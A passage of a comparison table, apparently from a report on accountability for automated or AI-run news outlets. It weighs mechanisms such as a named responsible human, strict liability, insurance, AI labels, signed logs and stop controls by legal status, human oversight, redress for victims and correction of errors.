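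| A named human | Law in France and Germany, with gaps elsewhere | No | Yes, if the person is real and has control | Only if the law adds a duty |
| Liability without fault | Existing libel law in England and Ireland; barred by *Gertz* in the US | No, but it encourages review of risky stories | Yes, if the operator has money | Encourages it |
| Compulsory insurance or a bond | No country appears to require it of news sites | No, though an insurer may set conditions | Pays the victim, but may leave nobody to explain | Only if the insurer insists |
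| AI labels | Law in the EU; awaiting the governor in New York | No | No, unless the label names the operator | Only if it gives an address that a person reads |
| Bot identification | Private member's bill in the UK | No | Helps to find the operator | No |
| Professional codes and press councils | Voluntary | Yes, where the code requires human oversight | To the council, but not to a court | Yes, for members |
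| Signed logs | Apparently not required of news sites | No | Provides evidence against an operator whom someone has found | Helps to trace the mistake |
| Correction deadline | Promised by Redazione Zero | No | No | Yes, if a person has to decide |
| Stop control with regular sign-in | Apparently not required of news sites | Only whether the outlet keeps running | Shows that someone was in charge | Stops further articles, but leaves old ones online |
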